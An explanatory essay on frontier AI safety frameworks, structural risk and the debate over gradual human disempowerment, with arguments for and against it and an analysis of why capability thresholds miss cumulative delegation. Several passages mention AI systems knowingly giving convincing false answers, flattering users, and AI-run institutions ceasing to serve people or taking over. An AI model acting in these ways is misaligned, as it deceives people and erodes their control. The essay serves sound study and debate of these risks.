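# Structural Risk and Gradual Disempowerment in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

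## What do frontier safety frameworks check, and what is a structural risk?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will find and limit the most severe risks of its most capable models, called frontier models. These risks are catastrophes, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, or a cyberattack taking down a power grid. The company tests a new model for the abilities such a catastrophe would require, and commits to adding safeguards if the model has them.

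Critics of the frameworks are concerned with a different kind of harm, called structural risk, which arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors. For example, thousands of firms and public offices could each hand some work and some decisions to AI for their own sensible reasons, and people could lose much of their influence over the economy and the state without any single model having failed a test. Whether a safety framework can detect such risks at all is disputed.

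### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, introduced the first framework, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic based its graded safety levels on the rules for handling dangerous pathogens in American laboratories, and it took advice from ARC Evals, a model-testing group now called METR. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published the first version of *The Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024.

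That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has listed Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax and three others as signatories without a framework.

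Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). Companies also revise their frameworks often, and Anthropic had reached its ninth version by July 2026.

### From a threat to a release decision

Most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence of steps, which is easiest to see in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Biological weapons are a good example because they are among the threats that companies most commonly cover, along with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

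Google DeepMind first identifies areas where future models seem most likely to contribute to severe harm. It has chosen four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions).

They then describe how a model could lead to the harm. For example, someone with an undergraduate degree in biology who wanted to cause an epidemic would have to obtain or make a pathogen and then spread it. That person might fail at each stage for lack of skill, and a model that supplied the missing skill would remove the obstacle.

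The company uses the path to set a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability at which it will call for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its main thresholds as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the paths its staff have foreseen. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first biological threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons capable of catastrophic damage. "Significantly help" needs a point of comparison, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI's equivalent threshold, as METR quotes it, compares the model's help with the tools a novice could have used in 2021. Whichever comparison a company chooses, the threshold describes what a model can do, so testers can look for the ability before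 anyone outside the company has used the model.

Developers then test their models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Google DeepMind tries to test a model with the extra software and computing power that a determined user would give it, because without them the model might look weaker than it is. The company also sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level to warn staff that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. It does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement.

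Tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that doubt can be enough to make a company act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Similarly, in August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities.

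Some safeguards restrict what users can get out of the model. Anthropic's biological protections, for example, include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous material), exemptions for trusted users, and payments to people who find ways around the defences. The other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

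The last step is the release decision. If a model has reached no threshold, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to a severe harm. If the model has reached a misuse threshold, staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will offer the model, and what comparable models are already on the market. For the most serious thresholds, they also draw on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

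A good deal of judgement goes into all this, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. The reviewers behind *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), who scored twelve developers, found many commitments so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. They calculated that a company which adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Nor do all the frameworks contain every step. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. (It counted before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.)

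A framework could get a perfect score and still only trace how particular models could lead to particular catastrophes. Anthropic's 2023 policy was explicitly limited to large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, and a footnote described "broader societal processes" as important but out of scope.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

More than four years earlier, the international politics scholars Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described what such a boundary leaves out. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they observed that writers usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant using AI for an unethical end, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident meant a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

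Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong, when many harms have causes further back. Their example is European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. No one had misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a mechanism but does not prove it.

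Misuse, accidents and structural risks differ in what would have had to change to prevent the harm. With misuse, we ask what would have happened if the malicious person had had other motives or no access to the tool. With an accident, we ask whether a more careful engineer would have prevented it. In a structural analysis, we start by suspecting that neither change would have made much difference, because somebody else in the same position would have faced the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what specific event set it off.

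They then describe two directions of influence.

In one direction, AI can affect structure by changing the situation in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to make harmful or risky choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles much easier to track, governments could lose that confidence, and one with purely defensive aims might feel it had to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is, but they thought the same reasoning applied to economic life, where AI could favour very large companies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and make personal data cheaper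 to collect and sell.

Existing structural pressures also shape how people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure to take the risk.

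Regulators and courts can change such pressures for every company in a country at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected the international version of the problem to be harder because no authority has that power over countries.

### Google DeepMind's definition

Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind, and his name appears on the paper in which the company's researchers gave structural risk a tighter definition. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published that April, dealt with severe harm from artificial general intelligence, by which they meant AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguished four areas of risk:

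- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, for instance to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system itself knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving convincing answers that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI that runs a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs repair.
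- **Structural risks:** harms that arise from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

Shah and colleagues grouped risks that call for similar remedies into four areas, and they warned that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. They focused on misuse and misalignment and left structural risks out of the paper's scope, largely because a developer has less power over them.

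The new definition is narrower than the 2019 idea, as the Uber crash shows. One engineer could probably have prevented that death by leaving the emergency brake on. The crash is therefore not a structural risk under Shah and colleagues' definition, since a change to one system's safety controls would have been enough. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, it is a model case of structural causes, because they ask how likely such crashes are across an industry in which every team feels the same pressure. Both readings are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and a good deal of confusion about structural risk comes from switching between them without saying so.

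### Is it a category at all?

If incentives are enough to make a risk structural, it is hard to find one that isn't. A company that skips a safety test to beat a rival to market is responding to incentives, and so is a researcher who publishes a dangerous method to advance their career. Krueger (2023) welcomed this conclusion in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, where he wrote that he thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, "like climate change". He objected that "accident" makes a foreseeable result of negligence sound like bad luck, and that "misuse" suggests malicious intent when almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

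Several readers objected. Rohin Shah, who two years later was first author on the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people do assign blame for accidents. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. He thought "structural" was the term that suggested no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep a clear distinction between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does what they never wanted. But he agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover every possibility, and gave his own example in which two countries at war each use an AI that faithfully pursues victory, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

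The usual answer to the charge of vagueness is that "structural" was never meant to name a separate category of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post whose author worked with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, presents structure as a perspective. Taking a structural view of a risk means looking for the incentives that make harmful choices more likely, which one can do for any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed. The post's author later wrote in the comments that the term mostly added a confusing abstraction to the simple point that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three.

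That answer is useful for deciding where to look for remedies. It is less useful for arguing that safety frameworks miss structural risks, because if every risk has a structural side, the frameworks plainly address some of them. For example, a classifier that blocks a request for help with a pathogen reduces the danger, whatever commercial pressures contributed to the model's release. The argument needs the narrower sense of structural risk, in which changing one person or one system would not have been enough to prevent the harm. Some risks fit that sense even though the wider category is vague. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* itself identifies cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence: markets that drift towards monopoly, the erosion of privacy, and a world in which capable, well-meaning people give AI systems more and more control because they cannot otherwise keep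 up with their rivals.

Gradual disempowerment is one kind of structural risk in this narrower sense. It is a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It could result from many separate decisions to rely on AI, each reasonable for the person or firm that made it, and reversing any one of them would do little to change the overall course.

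## How could people lose influence without any single model becoming dangerous?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea and gave it its fullest defence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that incremental improvements in AI could be enough to disempower people, even if no AI system tries to seize power and each one does roughly what its designers intended. One co-author, David Krueger, had criticised the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse in 2023. The group also published a version at a major machine-learning conference, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

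The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this idea in his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like", in which the world slowly fills with AI systems that are very good at hitting measurable targets, such as profits or reported satisfaction, while the things people cannot measure get worse. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a later forum essay, treats the 2025 paper as further support for Christiano's prediction that humanity might end up "going out with a whimper".

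Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 account of "accumulative" risk is closer in time and ends differently. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a build-up of many lesser harms, including manipulation, surveillance, security breaches and economic disruption, that weakens institutions until they collapse. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, institutions may keep working very efficiently but gradually stop serving people.

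### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments, economies and cultures today broadly give people what they want, for two reasons. People influence these systems explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government that lets its population starve loses its taxpayers and soldiers, and a company that treats its staff badly enough loses them to a competitor. This implicit influence works even if nobody in charge cares about anyone else.

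Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no one has ever lived in a society without it. Explicit influence, such as voting, also depends on it. An election result binds a losing president only if officials, police and soldiers accept it, and these people can refuse to serve a president who ignores it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect votes and purchases to have less influence as institutions rely less on people, even if elections and markets remain.

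They add that some incentives already reward harm. For instance, a company can profit from a product that is bad for its customers. AI systems might follow such incentives more effectively than human staff do, and so cause more harm.

### What happens when AI is the cheaper choice

Suppose an insurer can buy AI that handles claims as well as its staff, at a fraction of the cost. It can run as many copies as it likes for the price of the computing power, whereas a new claims handler takes years to train. Once one insurer switches, its rivals have to match its prices or lose customers. Managers then come under the same pressure. If the AI is good at judging which claims to pay, an insurer that waits for a person to approve each decision will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this at every level of the economy, with organisations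 that keep people in these roles losing to those that replace them. They also expect people to invest less in human skills once they believe AI will soon make those skills worthless, which would speed up the process.

The insurer's system could be accurate and polite and pass every test its developer has. It would not trigger a capability threshold, since processing claims is not a step towards a catastrophe.

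*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams did better work more cheaply, but their work reflected human values less well than that of people working without AI, a growing amount of important work would drift away from those values even though it still had a person's name on it.

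As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people might grow richer while their share of resources and decisions shrinks, from an absolute loss, in which they can no longer get what they need to live. Only the absolute loss would look like a disaster to the people experiencing it.

People could also lose influence over culture. Until now, people have made and passed on nearly all songs, news, jokes and political ideas. Beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and also keep the economy running, that check disappears, and ideas that are bad for people could spread without making society less productive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that disputes most of the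 paper's conclusions, calls this a great point.

The state depends on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. With AI, it could collect revenue from machines and keep order with fewer people who might refuse a command. Politicians could stay in office but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human decision-making might eventually look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

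### A budget that barely changes

A government could overlook how much less its revenue depends on people's work if the total changes little. Suppose it raises 70 units of tax from wages and 30 from capital, meaning profits, rents and investment income. AI then takes over a good deal of paid work, halving revenue from wages to 35 and doubling revenue from capital to 60. Total revenue falls by 5%, which a mild recession could also cause, but the share that comes from wages falls from 70% to about 37%.

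This dependence gives workers leverage when they withdraw their cooperation. Before the change, a strike that wiped out a fifth of wage revenue would have cost the government 14 units out of 100, leaving aside its effect on profits. Afterwards, the same strike would cost 7 out of 95, or about 7%. If capital revenue had tripled instead of doubling, total revenue would have risen to 125 and the workers' share would have dropped to 28%, leaving the government richer than before and even less dependent on workers.

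Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that this matters politically. These states live largely on income from a resource such as oil, so they depend less on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and concludes that a state funded by taxes on AI capital would lose its incentive to look after its people.

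That conclusion is too strong. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, though Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that hardly needs its citizens. Pensioners earn no wages but have a lot of influence in many elections. The share of revenue that comes from wages is at best a rough sign of how much a government needs its citizens, and a poor measure of what they can make it do. The budget also doesn't show who owns the capital. If people own it, the state has come to depend on those owners rather than on workers, and most of the argument about the paper is over whether the process stops there.

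### How one weakened system weakens the others

A public that saw this happening would normally use one system to protect another, perhaps by passing laws to save jobs or boycotting firms that dismissed their staff. Kulveit and colleagues think these connections between systems could work against people. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion in their favour, which then brings them more profit. AI could also give governments much more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

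In the insurance example, a parliament might debate a bill requiring a person to review every rejected claim. The insurers now have more money for lobbying, and they can truthfully say that foreign competitors face no such rule. Few claims handlers are left to strike or to explain to legislators what a good review involves. Many customers have come to like getting an answer in seconds. The bill could still pass, but its supporters are weaker in all these respects than they would have been ten years earlier.

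If this went far enough, people could no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues consider that an existential catastrophe in itself. They add that it could plausibly lead to extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources, and AI-run institutions would have other uses for them.

### Which steps are argued and which assumed

The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Rentier states are evidence for this, though they can be interpreted in other ways. The paper also argues from incentives that competition disadvantages those who keep people involved in decisions, but it doesn't estimate how large that disadvantage is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presses this point by asking for concrete activities that would harm people but that companies or states would still have strong reasons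 to pursue. It also asks how those reasons compare with powerful people's wish to stay in control.

The argument depends most on the assumption that AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role, including supervision. If people stay necessary in an important role, they keep some leverage there.

Kulveit and colleagues also partly assume that feedback between the economy, culture and the state will harm people. They show that these systems affect one another, but so far those links have mostly helped people. In the comments on the forum post, a co-author wrote that he saw no reason why such closely tied systems could not go wrong together. The post's author replied that the paper had not made clear to him why three systems that start out in decent shape would not keep each other that way. The co-author is right that the systems could fail together, but the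 paper's argument depends on this being likely. The best reason to expect it is that the need for human work supports all three systems, so losing that need would weaken them together.

The claim that people would lose influence permanently needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes to catastrophe, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. By that definition, AI doing what people used to do is not a catastrophe in itself. The danger is losing the means to reverse it, such as courts that can overrule an AI system or enough people who still know how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think those means would weaken, but they do not show that all of them would disappear.

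### Would people with AI advisers let it happen?

If AI systems are aligned with their users, meaning roughly that they pursue what those users want, presumably they would warn people who were losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* emphasizes this point, arguing that the leading AI countries and companies are few and that their heads could ask truthful, superhumanly capable assistants where events were going. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to reward cooperation and punish cheating. Because the process is gradual, people could study it as it unfolded and use AI to help respond. The post concludes that most work on the problem can wait, unlike work on sudden takeovers, where a late response may be useless.

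Kulveit and his co-authors answered in the comments. One reply was that seeing a problem does not settle who should give something up to solve it. Two countries might both want to slow down and still disagree about how to divide the benefits, because there is no obviously correct split. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Another reply was that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a century and his AI takes over afterwards. If enough of his rivals accept it, a leader who cares about the longer term may have to accept it too in order to compete. A third commenter who sided with the paper asked why leaders so often appoint and listen to bad advisers today, when better ones are available.

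Kulveit also questioned whom the assistants would be aligned with. He expects the AI in a ministry or corporation to serve the institution, and he thinks people at the top of large institutions already serve them more than they direct them. A government AI loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into something like a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. If the AI were loyal to the state instead, officeholders might end up approving whatever it proposed. The critic asked why officeholders would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

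Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said that the scenario does not need misaligned AI if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He agreed that the scenario fails if "aligned" means something as ambitious as carrying out the considered will of all humanity. The critic accepted this clarification but said that, with AI aligned in Kulveit's modest sense, he would still worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. The two therefore also disagree about how much good advice can do.

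*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a further reason why people might not react. Someone who loses a job or a vote can recognise the loss. But culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so if AI gradually changed what they found meaningful or worth defending, they would experience this as a change in what they wanted. On this view, consumer boycotts and elections offer little protection, since both rely on people feeling that something is wrong. The argument has some merit, since people find it hard to judge their own upbringing from the outside. But it is nearly impossible to test, because both complaint and silence could be counted as evidence for it. People also often object to changes in their culture, sometimes for generations.

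The most useful part of the exchange may be the critic's attempt to make the scenario more plausible. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and justify what they are already doing. Truthful assistants exist, but they sell poorly because they make their makers and users look bad. When the minority who use them warn other people, those people take the warnings as an attack on their own status. Meanwhile, more people come to believe that handing the future to AI is right or inevitable. The critic finds this version more convincing than he expected, but still guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

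### Owners and officials

If wages did disappear, all the income that used to go to workers would go to the owners of capital, who are human. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues on these grounds that people as a whole need not lose economic power. AI could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and a state could tax whatever was left. Since people would have the money, they would also decide which cultural products sold. Officials would keep their legal powers. On this account, the likely result is that a few owners, executives and officials gain enormous power over everyone else.

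Kulveit replied that legal ownership is a fragile kind of power. Property rights hold because a state enforces them, so people who live on investments or redistributed taxes depend more on the state's continued support than people who can earn a wage do. Another defender of the paper said that a worker who loses her savings can go on working, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit also pointed to the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. The king had a lot of say in how they did it and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has practically no say in how the money is collected or spent.

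A commenter on the same post disputed the comparison, pointing out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after going to war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power knowing what had happened to those who refused. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover by force followed by some sensible surrenders. The commenter also allowed for a slower influence, since kings and aristocrats read writers who argued for giving more power to the people, and some were persuaded. He doubted that AI would have the same effect, because groups that wanted people to stay in charge could also use AI to produce witty and persuasive material.

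Neither side has shown where the process would end, but the critic accepts that states have less reason to put most citizens' interests first once those citizens' work has no economic value. He also accepts that a few people could end up with nearly all the power without plotting for it, because they let markets and cultural change take their course. For someone outside that small group, it may not matter much whether its members remain in charge or take orders from AI-run institutions. Either way, most of humanity could lose its influence without any single model becoming dangerous. The objection is a good one against the claim that all humans would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most would.

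Ordinary voters could demand a share of the capital while their votes are still effective. The post suggests that a state could tax AI and give every citizen a sum to invest, letting them draw only the returns, so that they wouldn't depend on a new decision to redistribute each year. This would help only if it came early enough and the state continued to enforce everyone's ownership of their share.

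### Earlier machines and slow adoption

Living standards have generally risen despite repeated predictions that new machines would bring ruin. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, but say it depended on the economy still needing people for tasks that machines hadn't taken over. They say this need may not last, because a technology that could do nearly all tasks, including the new ones it created, would remove it.

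Research on past automation gives some support to both sides. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting and inventory clerks and concludes that the effect on wages depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it removes the simpler parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. If it removes the hardest parts, more people can do what is left, and pay tends to fall. Automation can therefore hurt workers whose expertise it replaces even if its average record is good. In both cases, though, people still do some work for pay. The disempowerment scenario begins when they no longer do, and we can't infer from past automation whether that will ever happen.

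The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will lose influence in this way, at least on any timescale worth planning for. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they treat inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them as separate stages, and expect the whole process to transform the economy over decades. They consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, with a growing share of human work devoted to controlling AI. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that the industrial revolution redefined work almost completely, and that most future tasks may consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

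Slow adoption would help, because laws, unions and schools would have time to adjust, but it does not refute the mechanism, which could operate over fifty years as well as over five. The prediction about supervision challenges the mechanism more directly. If companies find that they cannot run AI well without human controllers, they will still need people, and those people will keep their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that supervision is a cost like any other, and that a firm that learns to manage with less of it will undercut its rivals. Who is right depends on how much human supervision improves the results once AI is very capable, and on whether courts and insurers insist on it anyway. The phrase "people and organisations" also groups together two things that the paper distinguishes, since an organisation can remain firmly in control of its AI while needing its workers less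 and less.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says that some of the essay's predictions have already failed, but grants that the essay may prove closer to the truth about the labour market in 2035. Narayanan has kept to the essay's general approach. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says "maybe" to the idea that AI agents will soon take everyone's jobs. He warns against inferring this from rising benchmark scores, because a system's usefulness in a real workplace depends on more than its capability.

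### Would societies slide without a fight?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out most of what happens in politics. He objects that they assume AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power, as if that loss would not disrupt the progress. In his view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that would slow the process down.

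Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike in part to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička can imagine politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and a movement of those who have lost work or autonomy because of it. He also points out that predictions change behaviour. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to displace humanity could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development, which he calls a "social singularity".

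Kulveit and colleagues briefly mention revolt and expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to contain it. Their argument also implies another answer, since many of the methods on Jedlička's list work by withholding something that others need. The Writers Guild had power because studios needed scripts. If studios could get scripts they liked just as well from AI, the same strike would do them little harm. Resistance may therefore be most effective early on, when fewer people feel they have reason to resist. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

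Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that would be global and permanent, and he argues that this assumes that all countries would adopt AI in much the same way. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might cope better, while the Chinese Communist Party could restrict the technology for its own reasons. Competition between countries would tend to reduce these differences, as it does between the insurers, because a state that limited AI might fall behind economically or militarily. But many countries have survived for a long time beside richer and stronger neighbours. The loss would be global only if the pressure were so strong that no country could keep its people in charge, and the paper does not establish that it would be.

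## Why would a capability threshold fail to register such a loss?

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people are slowly handing their influence to AI systems that do roughly what their buyers want. Every new model could still pass its developer's tests while this happens. Some of the reasons apply to any capability threshold, while others apply only to the thresholds companies have chosen so far, which they could change.

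### The release rule and the argument against it

Anthropic came close to writing the rule out in full in the version of its policy from May 2025. It could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold but the company had put the required safeguards in place. For each threat that a company tracks, the rule in symbols is:

Release is acceptable if C < T or R ≤ r.

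C is the model's measured capability and T is the threshold. R is the risk that remains after safeguards, and r is the most risk the company will accept. Companies rarely give r a number. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

The second half of the rule matters in practice. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that August that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the "High" level. Whether or not the release was the right decision, the threshold registered the kind of danger it was designed for.

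The argument that it would not register a gradual loss of influence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company's decision on a release depends only on C and R for the threats it tracks.
2. How much influence people lose depends on how much they delegate to AI, added up over all models, users and years.
3. That total can grow a great deal without changing C or R for any model.
4. Therefore, every release could pass while people lose most of their influence.

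Two imaginary worlds with the same models, test results and safeguards illustrate the third premise. In one, insurers and ministries use the models to help their staff, while in the other they have handed most of their decisions over to the models. Testers in both worlds would measure the same capabilities, and companies would release the same models. Someone who knew only that every release had passed could not tell which world they lived in.

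Usage does count under the rule when a company such as Google DeepMind considers how widely to offer a model that has reached a misuse threshold. But it affects R only for the threat that the threshold covers. For example, a million insurance employees who use a model lawfully add almost nothing to the risk of an epidemic.

The second premise is more controversial because it holds only if delegation can reduce people's influence. Anyone who expects supervisors, owners or voters to stay in charge no matter how much work AI does will reject it. The conclusion is also only that every release *could* pass, and how likely that is depends on how closely capability and delegation move together.

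### Ten years in which every release passes

Suppose that each quarter, a country's firms delegate to AI 3% of the decisions that people in them still make. After *n* quarters, people make 0.97ⁿ of the decisions they make today, which is about 89% after one year, 54% after five and 30% after ten. Developers release new models throughout the decade, and each one stays below every threshold or has adequate safeguards.

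The models do not need to improve for this calculation to hold. A firm might delegate more because its staff have come to trust the software, or because a competitor has cut its prices. The number of decisions newly delegated each quarter also falls, from 3 of the original 100 in the first quarter to about 0.9 in the fortieth, so an official who looked only at the latest figures might think the problem was going away.

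The 3% is invented, and the calculation gives an order for stationery the same weight as a decision to dismiss a hundred people. It also assumes that delegation is never reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but notes that such a number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. People could be making 30% of decisions whether everyone has kept some say or only a few executives have.

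If people also took back 1% of the delegated decisions each quarter, perhaps after mistakes or complaints, they would make about 40 of the original 100 decisions after ten years, and the number would eventually settle at 25 instead of falling towards zero. If they took back 3%, it would settle at 50. But if firms gradually lost the staff who knew how to do the work, people would take back a smaller share of decisions, and the number would settle at a lower level. Whether people can reverse delegation may therefore matter more than how much they have delegated at any one time, and a test of a model's abilities measures neither.

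### What the tests look at

Developers mostly apply the rule to one model at a time, while the harm adds up across many. If five developers of equal size supplied the firms in the example, each would account for only 0.6 of the 3 decisions delegated in the first quarter. Anthropic acknowledges in its July 2026 policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. Its Risk Reports cover all of its deployed models together, and it has considered how large the risk from automated research would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. But adding models together only helps if the company adds up the right quantity. The risk that someone builds a weapon, even summed over every model in the world, does not include the insurers' delegated decisions.

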